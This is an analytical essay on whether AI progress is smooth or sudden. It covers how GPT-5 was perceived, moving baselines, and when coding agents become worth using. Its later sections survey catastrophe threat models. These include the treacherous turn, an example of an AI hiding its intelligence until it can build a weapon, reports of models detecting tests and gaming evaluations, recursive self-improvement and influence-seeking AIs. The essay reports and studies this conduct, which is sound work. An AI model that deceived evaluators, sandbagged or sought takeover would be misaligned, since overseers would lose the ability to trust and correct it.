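People who expect a leap can object that none of these technologies could do research on its own successors. AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate, so the claim that AI's loop will do so needs specific evidence. The group also notes that such a loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The number of past jumps is therefore a poor guide to whether such a loop will take off. It is more relevant that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, though these trends were deliberately selected as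 likely to contain jumps.

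## How familiarity, release timing and use shape impressions

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators called it incremental, and some concluded that AI progress was stalling. New Scientist described its gains as modest, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". But Epoch AI calculated from METR's data that GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The widely admired step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had increased it 36-fold, and Epoch considers both increases consistent with the long-term trend.

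Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article that collected the press reaction, treats the smaller multiple for GPT-5 as a relative slowdown but points out that the gap between releases was also shorter. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. On average, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the earlier period and every 6.2 months in the later one, so the pace hardly changed.

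On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, the later step was larger. However, for GPT-3 they used text-davinci-001, an improved version from 2021 that could follow instructions, which the original could barely do. People who started with the original in 2020 saw more progress by 2023 than this comparison includes.

Ho and colleagues suggest that their numbers clash with people's impressions partly because data on older models is sparse, and partly because many more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

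### Ten steps instead of one

After GPT-4, ten models set successive records on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 was the tenth. Epoch's published scores show how much each model improved on the previous record.

| New record-holder | Release | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.2 |
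| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 |

Someone who moved straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gained 23.8 points at once, while someone who switched to every new record-holder gained the same total in ten steps, eight of which were 2.5 points or smaller. Steps that small are hard to detect even with benchmarks, since Epoch's 90% interval for o3 alone is 3.2 points wide.

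GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by only about 2 points in seven weeks.

Release timing also helped GPT-4 look impressive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 with GPT-3.5, whose technology was already almost a year old. GPT-4 followed three and a half months later. Its time horizon was about nine times as long as GPT-3.5's, an increase that takes about 20 months at METR's long-run rate. People who first met language models through ChatGPT saw about 20 months of progress in less than four, a pace no company could have kept up by releasing its models promptly. Obsolete calls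 the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 perhaps the most relevant comparison, because it is what astonished early users.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that more frequent releases explain the disappointment with GPT-5 better than a slowdown does. Interconnects' launch-time blog post *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* makes the same point and calls GPT-5 "a solid step" on the trend line. The index supports this explanation, since its growth sped up in 2024 and stayed fast.

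The disappointed observers had a small point, though. GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3, released sixteen weeks earlier, whereas the frontier's usual pace would have produced a gain of 4.3 points in that time. But it scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, released eight weeks earlier, which is slightly more than the usual 2.2. Over intervals this short, whether progress seems to have slowed depends on which predecessor is used for comparison.

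### What the name led people to expect

Many people expected GPT-5 to repeat the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The blog post *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, by a self-described non-technical observer, admits to this expectation. It says the expectation failed because GPT-5 had no increase in pretraining compute comparable to the roughly hundredfold growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford describes an unofficial rule behind OpenAI's numbering. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had each supposedly used about ten times as much effective compute as the model before, so GPT-5 should have used ten times as much as GPT-4.5. But GPT-5's final training run used less than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains, although the total including experiments was probably higher. By then, OpenAI was getting much of its improvement from reasoning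 training, which the old numbering didn't reflect.

Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which introduced reasoning. Obsolete would have given it to o3, whose results OpenAI announced in December 2024. Either model would have been an earlier and less capable GPT-5 than the real one, but would probably have seemed a bigger leap because it brought something new.

OpenAI made matters worse by promoting GPT-5 heavily and then launching it badly. It withdrew older models without warning, presented mislabelled charts and often left users unsure which model had answered them. These mistakes shaped the first week of reviews, although they didn't change what the model could do.

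Wildeford had predicted in writing that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Wildeford called GPT-5 both incremental and "very on-trend", and did not change his expectations about when AI would reach human level. The o3 demonstration had suggested that reasoning training might make models improve extremely quickly during 2025. The GPT-5 result counted against that hypothesis, because such rapid improvement should have made GPT-5 much better than it was.

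Some specialists saw a slowdown. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader called the improvements less dramatic than those of "those first couple of releases". This fairly describes how the releases felt, but it is weak evidence about the technology because it compares a step of a few months with steps of two or three years. New Scientist's reporter, who also saw a slowdown, pointed Obsolete to two benchmarks, MMLU and HumanEval, but both were close to saturation. On the harder SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

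Impressions like these can change quickly. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* quotes Daniel Eth, who suggested that if another company released a better model, the story could switch from AI hitting a wall to OpenAI losing its lead. Three months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index.

### Moving baselines

Psychologists and climate researchers have studied how people perceive slow trends. Their experiments did not involve AI, so the results apply to it only by analogy, but they test some of the same explanations under better-controlled conditions.

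*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) studied what Americans regard as normal weather. It counted how many of 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 mentioned the weather in each county and week. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season. But they stopped remarking on unusual cold when their county had had the same cold for more than five years running. The pattern fits a baseline of the weather from two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

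Over time, people found extreme temperatures less worth mentioning, but they still minded them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. When the researchers applied the moving baseline to climate projections for this century, the perceived warming stayed close to zero, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal.

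The arithmetic of a moving baseline is simple. If progress is steady and an observer compares each new model with one from a fixed time ago, then:

perceived advance = rate of progress × age of the baseline

At 14 ECI points a year, an observer who compares new models with those from three months earlier sees an advance of 3.5 points, and one who compares them with models from two years earlier sees 28. These gaps stay the same however capable the models become, so the first observer could watch AI go from writing simple functions to running large projects and call every model along the way incremental.

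AI users probably have much more recent baselines than people do for weather. Obsolete argues that people compare a new model with the best alternative, which may be a few weeks old. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 has an old baseline without intending to. Both kinds of observer are common. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day.

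A different bias affects people who follow METR's graph in hours. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series of numbers and graphs. Often two thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. Suppose the time horizon has grown eightfold in a year, from 38 minutes to 5 hours. Someone who expects it to grow by the same number of hours next year will predict about 9 hours. If the growth rate holds, it will reach about 40 hours, which will seem like a leap even though the trend hasn't changed.

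Familiarity can make steady progress look small, while thinking in hours can make it look explosive. The same person could have both reactions, unimpressed by each release but amazed by a graph of the past two years.

### Sudden shifts in yes-or-no results

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the form of the data affects how abrupt a trend appears. They told 799 people about a fictional town with a lake where residents skated in winter. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures over about 80 years, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

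Participants who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake-graph group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The difference also appeared with records from five real lakes.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether the data contained a sudden shift. The researchers had generated both kinds of graph with a constant rate of change, so the correct answer was no. But 73% of those who saw the lake graph said there was a shift, as did 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. People who perceived a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher.

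A statistical model that weighed the evidence optimally made a similar mistake. A run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a change in the underlying rate when the data are yes-or-no, whereas ordinary variation can explain the same gradual change in temperature data. The illusion may therefore come partly from the data and partly from a weakness in human reasoning.

AI users see many yes-or-no results. A coding agent either fixes the bug or doesn't, and a programmer who remembers a series of failures followed by a series of successes may conclude that something changed suddenly in between. Liu's study of climate graphs is a distant comparison, though, because its participants saw 80 years of data at once, while programmers rely on memory and give their agents different tasks each month.

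Software that analyses benchmark scores can raise false alarms too. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations in AI progress by running it on artificial data in which models improved at a constant rate. It reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and from 14% to 54% of the time depending on the noise in the data and the length of the period. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

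### Who notices an improvement

Wildeford expected specialists and ordinary users to disagree about GPT-5. Experienced testers were mostly unimpressed, including the mathematician Daniel Litt, who did not find it noticeably better at mathematics. But about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users didn't pay, and many had never used OpenAI's best models. With GPT-5, they got faster answers with fewer false statements, and no longer had to choose between models with names like 4o and o4. Interconnects also predicted that nearly all users would be happy with the upgrade.

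These were predictions from the time of the launch. Some evidence came from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. GPT-5 took first place there, but Wildeford gives this little weight because most voters ask questions that any good model can answer, so they can't tell a good model from a great one.

People whose questions a model already answers well have little room to notice improvement, just as a benchmark near its ceiling has little room to measure it. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on one person's everyday questions from 97% to 98%, on a programmer's tasks from 40% to 60%, and on a mathematician's research problems from 0% to 1%. The programmer will probably notice a leap, and the other two will notice almost nothing. As models improve, the people best placed to notice further progress are those with increasingly hard problems.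 Obsolete argues that this is why non-experts largely missed the fast progress of reasoning models in mathematics and programming.

Specialists can also be surprised by how fast models improve. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. About a month later, after METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence) that the forecast already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

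The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in November were far below the revised forecast, though METR had changed its tasks, so this isn't a clean test. The revision may still have been an overreaction to a single impressive model.

Spending time with a chatbot can also improve people's opinion of it. In the experiment reported in *Tailored to you*, which was about personalisation rather than upgrades, participants rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over several sessions. This happened in every condition. The participants may have been learning what to ask for. If so, someone who uses a model for months may credit its developer with improvements that came from practice.

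*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat logs from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to measure how much they varied the way they expressed their requests. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into habits and varied very little. When they switched to GPT-4, they began to experiment again, about as much as new users do.

The logs record what people typed and contain no ratings of the two models. But the finding suggests another way an upgrade could seem larger than it is. A user who tries new kinds of requests only after a release may discover an ability that the previous model already had and credit it to the new one.

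### When a coding agent becomes worth using

Willison's account of Claude Opus 4.5 is about usefulness more than capability. Anthropic had introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, nine months earlier, but Willison hadn't used it daily because correcting its mistakes took up too much of the time it saved. He found that Opus 4.5 was the first model whose default result was generally right, and that using it was clearly faster than working alone for most everyday coding problems.

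A simple calculation shows how a small improvement can have this effect. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole task by hand. With a success rate of p, the average saving is:

minutes saved = 60p − 30

| Agent's success rate | Average minutes saved per task | Worth using? |
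|---|---|---|
| 40% | −6 | No |
| 50% | 0 | Makes no difference |
| 60% | 6 | Yes |
| 70% | 12 | Yes |
| 80% | 18 | Yes |

Each increase of 10 percentage points in the agent's success rate saves another 6 minutes, so the benefit grows smoothly, but the programmer's behaviour changes abruptly. It makes sense to give the agent none of these tasks at 45% and all of them at 55%.

Habits can then widen the gap. A programmer who has learned to trust the agent may spend less time checking its work. If instructing and checking take 15 minutes instead of 30, the saving at an 80% success rate rises from 18 minutes to 33. The programmer can also run several agents at once, which was pointless when each needed constant correction.

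The break-even point depends on the work. An agent that writes a throwaway script needs little checking, so it is worth using even at a low success rate, while one that changes a bank's payment system may not be worth using even at 95%. If these thresholds varied widely and people judged them accurately, programmers as a group would adopt agents gradually, and each would date the inflection point differently. Willison and Karpathy both dated it to the last weeks of 2025, which suggests that something affected many programmers at once.

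Release timing, as well as the models themselves, shaped programmers' impressions. Willison points out that the new agents arrived just before the December holidays, when many programmers had time to experiment, and that by January those programmers were ready to use the agents for real work. Some might have reached the same conclusion about an earlier model if they had spent as much time with it.

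### Why Epoch's index showed no leap

Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 on Epoch's index, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier, scored 153.06. Gemini's lead equals about eleven weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The 90% intervals overlap slightly (148.00 to 152.68 for Opus and 151.28 to 155.05 for Gemini), but the scores are no reason to single out Opus.

A single score hides differences between models' strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months before Opus 4.5, did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, which found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores: one close to general capability, and one he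 called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A programmer could therefore have good reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to a model with a higher overall score.

Willison was also comparing Opus 4.5 with earlier models in Claude Code, and each new record among Anthropic's models had beaten the last by a larger margin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which launched together with Claude Code in February 2025, scored 141.80. The next records were 143.02, 144.44, 146.93 and 149.97, the last set by Opus 4.5. That final gain of 3.0 points came only eight weeks after the previous record. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but a user of Anthropic's models would have seen some acceleration that the overall frontier didn't show.

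First-hand reports are weak evidence of usefulness because they can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. Before starting, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. The tools were older than Opus 4.5, so Willison may well be right about the later tools.

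Finished work is better evidence. Willison lists eight releases of two software projects, mostly made with Claude Fable 5.2, in the three weeks before 24 November 2026. He says they solve problems he had been putting off for years.

The date an observer gives for an inflection point can also depend on when they happen to try the right task. In a talk published on 27 September 2026, Willison reassured people that designing a fun game was still a human skill. In October he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing and adjusting the game, and the result was deeply entertaining. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the model that changed Willison's mind was already available when the talk appeared.

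### From more code to more software

A sudden change in how programmers work may not suddenly change what they deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it k times as fast. Then:

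new time per release = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, each release would take 77% as long, and a team could produce 30% more releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, the increase could not exceed 56% unless the other steps also became faster. These shares are illustrative, chosen to match the published figures. Some of the additional code may also have gone into unreleased projects or larger releases, which a count of releases would miss.

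The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own speed, and AI affects the economy only after the later ones. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

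Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations have to learn from experience which tasks they can safely hand over, and laws and professional rules change slowly. They call AI a "normal" technology because they expect people and institutions to largely control how fast it transforms the world. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity, which was transformative.

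If they are right, a leap in capability could look gradual in economic statistics, so slow productivity growth would be poor evidence that the models were improving smoothly. According to Interconnects, developers are building useful abilities into models faster than companies turn them into products, so new products could also keep changing people's work for some time after the models had stopped improving.

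Cybersecurity shows how quickly effects can appear when the later stages are short. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The organisations didn't have to redesign their work much, because they already had teams and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and could check each reported flaw.

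The timing strongly suggests that AI caused the increase, though other models and more human effort may have contributed. Part of the increase may be temporary, since a new tool can quickly uncover flaws that built up over years. The total also counts disclosures, which don't make software safer until developers write a fix for each flaw and users install it. Those steps may still take as long as they did before.

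## Which accounts of catastrophe need a discontinuity

Most of the best-known accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which researchers call threat models, are compatible with smooth progress. In several, a jump in capability would make the catastrophe more likely, mainly by leaving people less time to notice the danger and respond. A jump is necessary only for a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

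| Threat model | What has to be true | Role of a jump in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods fail once AI is much more general | Methods that worked on weaker AIs fail on one that people can't stop | Helpful, and required only if there is no warning |
| AI speeds up AI research | Each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency | Irrelevant |
| People gradually lose control | Institutions come to rely on AI and stop relying on people | Irrelevant |
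| Misuse | A harmful skill becomes reliable for people who lacked it | Helpful |

### Safety methods that fail at a threshold

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers have to make AI safe on the "first critical try". The argument has four main premises:

1. AI can become capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. Developers can safely test their methods only on AIs weaker than that.
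3. The methods stop working somewhere between the AIs they tested and the first one that could win.
4. Nobody can undo a failure at that level.

None of these premises involves a jump. Steady progress can cross a dangerous threshold, just as a person climbing a cliff at a steady pace eventually passes the height from which a fall is fatal, even though the cliff looks the same just above that height as just below it. Yudkowsky does expect capabilities to grow fast, and thinks this could break several safety methods at once. That would make the third premise more likely, but the premise could also be true if growth were slow.

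A small gain in capability can change an AI's behaviour abruptly by giving it an option it didn't have before. An AI that wanted to escape human control but expected to fail would have a reason to behave well. A slightly more capable AI with the same goals might expect to succeed, and would then have a reason to try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Gradualists can argue that safety methods that work on the strongest harmless AI should also work on the first dangerous one, because smooth progress would make the two nearly the same. A treacherous turn could make those methods fail even if capability grew smoothly, but this assumes that the AI has such goals and can hide them.

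Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how hiding could make smooth progress look sudden. An AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build the weapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year, so people would see disappointing progress and then a leap. Bengio and colleagues report that existing models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This falls far short of a plan to hide its abilities for a year, but it makes reassuring test results less reliable.

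Nate Soares's essay *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) introduced the "sharp left turn", the best-known version of this threat model. Soares expects that some AI will eventually become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't carry over to those fields. He argues that experience corrects an AI's factual mistakes, since a wrong belief about chemistry will make its experiments fail, but that nothing comparable corrects wrong values.

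The name "sharp left turn" suggests a sudden event, and Soares describes one. But *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), by Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, breaks the argument into separate claims and marks two as optional. These are that capabilities in different fields improve at the same time, and that they improve in an abrupt transition. The other three claims are that capabilities spread to many fields, that the old safety methods fail as this happens, and that people can't step in. People might be unable to step in because the change is too fast to notice, or because they notice it but can't find a better method in time. Only the first possibility depends much on speed.

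A jump matters most for how much warning people get. AI failures may become visible at one level of capability, for instance when developers catch a model trying to deceive them, and irreversible at a higher one. With steady exponential growth:

warning time = gap between the two levels, in doublings × doubling time

If the gap is two doublings, people get 14 months of warning when capability doubles every 7 months, and about 7 months when it doubles every 3.6 months. A jump removes the warning completely only if it covers the whole gap. By one way of counting, OpenAI's o1 was 15 months ahead of the earlier trend. An advance of that size would cover a gap of one year's progress, but not a gap of five years' progress. Nobody has measured the gap, and much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the gradualists is about how wide it is and whether people would learn the right lessons while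 crossing it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects this idea to the current debate over recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

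Whether the process speeds up or fizzles out depends on a race between two effects. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an equation that economists use for this:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. β is larger if good ideas become harder to find at a faster rate.

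Once AIs do all the research, L depends on A as well, because more efficient software allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips. With a fixed amount of computing power, the equation becomes:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio λ ÷ β, usually called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours judges from estimates of past research that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

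The table shows what several values of r would mean if the first doubling took a year and twice as many researchers did twice as much work (λ = 1).

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 34 months | 96 months | 272 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |

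Apart from 1, these values come from Forethought. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The estimates of r are based on how software improved in response to human research, so they may not hold for AI researchers. The range also includes both progress that soon fizzles out and doublings that soon take weeks.

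No row in the table contains a jump. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and nobody could say which day the explosion began. Christiano accepts that AI will eventually produce runaway growth, but expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky replies that even a long, smooth trend gives little reason to expect the same pace in the future. Computer chips doubled in density about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. If minds running a million times faster did the same work, and nothing else slowed them down, a doubling would take 47 seconds. Other things would slow them down, starting with the time it takes to build a chip factory, but the example shows that the old doubling time depended as much on how fast the engineers thought as on the chips themselves.

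### Why smooth feedback could produce large steps

An improved AI can't contribute to research until it is finished, so the feedback comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In one of his examples, each round adds the square of the current capability, so capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. These four rounds contain 1, 1.6, 2.8 and 5.4 doublings. Anyone who saw only the finished AIs would see larger and larger leaps, even though the same rule applies in every round.

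The rounds also slow growth. Without them, capability in this example would reach infinity by the time the first round ended, but with rounds of fixed length it never does, no matter how much each one adds. Capability could reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrank towards zero fast enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely because training a new model will always take some time. He still thinks growth could be much faster than exponential for a while.

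Ord lists several ways fast feedback could lead to catastrophe. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and the deliberations of companies and governments. A single AI with bad goals could corrupt all of its successors. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with far stronger AI. And larger steps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate systems. So even if the feedback doesn't need a discontinuity to work, it might eventually produce something that looks like one.

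### Naam's objections

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Today's loop would then be at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is just enough. If Naam's measure of strength were the same as r, each doubling would take at least 16 times as long as the one before. Naam argues that AI progress already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

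An AI company could try to compensate by running very many AI researchers at once. Naam (2026) replies in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that additional agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. This corresponds to a low value of λ in Ord's equation. Halving λ also halves r, so Forethought's central estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

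Later evidence has weakened one of Naam's arguments. In September 2026 he wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But a doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. Researchers who get much better tools will speed up at first even if r is 0.4, then slow down as the easier ideas run out. Growth in computing power can keep the pace up for longer. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to watch several rounds of improvement while accounting for growth in computing power.

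Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a different objection, doubting that automating AI research would quickly lead to an AI that is superhuman at everything. An AI needs a supply of problems to get good at solving them, and Reed thinks that only slow and expensive contact with the real world provides it. If so, AI could become superb at programming and AI research within months, while its skill at running a hospital would improve only as fast as hospitals put it to use. This would remove much of the danger of a sudden intelligence explosion inside a data centre, but not the dangers that come from programming skill alone, such as cyberattacks.

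### Catastrophes made of small changes

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong without any sudden advance. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. For example, an AI used to reduce reported crime can prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them. While the AI is weak, a lower number usually means less crime. A more capable AI finds more ways to lower the number without reducing crime, and the same happens with company profits and voters' stated satisfaction. Eventually people can't tell what is really going on, and they rely on the same systems to find out.

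In the second, some AIs learn to seek influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to get it. They remain useful for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack strains the systems everyone depends on, many AIs stop cooperating at about the same time, and people can't recover. The technology improves gradually in this account, but the collapse takes days or weeks. A sudden catastrophe would therefore not show that AI had advanced suddenly.

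Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give an account in *Gradual Disempowerment* that doesn't require AIs to seek influence. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government funded by income tax has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and content, and one that relies on human soldiers is limited in what it can order them to do. If AI takes over the work, most tax revenue might come from AI companies, and the government would have less reason to care what citizens want. They compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue.

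Each step in this process can be reasonable. A company that keeps human staff loses customers to a cheaper rival, and a government that forbids AI labour falls behind its neighbours. Every AI might do exactly what its owner asks. The account also has to assume that AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role and that people don't use the power they still have to stop the process. Critics can object that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, but property and elections depend on institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would themselves be changing.

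The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

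A simple calculation shows how slow damage can add up to a large risk. Imagine that each year brings a shock, and that the chance of its exceeding a given size halves with every unit of size. A society that can withstand shocks up to size 10 has about a 0.1% chance of collapse each year. If AI gradually reduces that limit to 5, the chance rises to about 3%, or 32 times as much. No single year would stand out. (The numbers are invented, and real shocks may follow another pattern.)

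On these accounts, an abrupt advance might even be safer, because people tend to react to shocks. Americans in the study of Twitter posts stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. If people compare AI's role in government or business with what it was the year before, they may never find a moment to object.

Christiano takes little comfort in gradual progress itself. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His reasoning resembled that of the 2019 essay. He said that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

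This warning is compatible with Christiano's old forecast that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one, because the forecast was about the economy. But a four-year doubling that started in November 2026 would not finish until late 2030, so a takeover within three years would probably come before even the slower doubling was complete. Yudkowsky had this outcome in mind when he rejected the forecast as a test.

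### Misuse of skills that become reliable

In the misuse threat model, AI gives people who want to cause great harm the skill they lack, before defenders can make that harm difficult or survivable. The AI only has to be good enough to help people who aren't experts. It doesn't need goals of its own or more ability than the best human experts.

How reliable AI advice must be to enable an attack depends on how quickly and safely an attacker can try again. A criminal trying to break into computers can often retry within minutes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need months for each attempt and could be caught or injured. Two attempts at 5% succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, while two at 50% do so 75% of the time. Smooth improvement should therefore show up first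 in cybercrime, as a rising number of incidents. In biology, there could be no incidents for years, and then the risk could rise quickly once the advice became reliable. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps making the same mistake.

Developers have already had to act without knowing whether their models had crossed such a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the companies hadn't found that they would.

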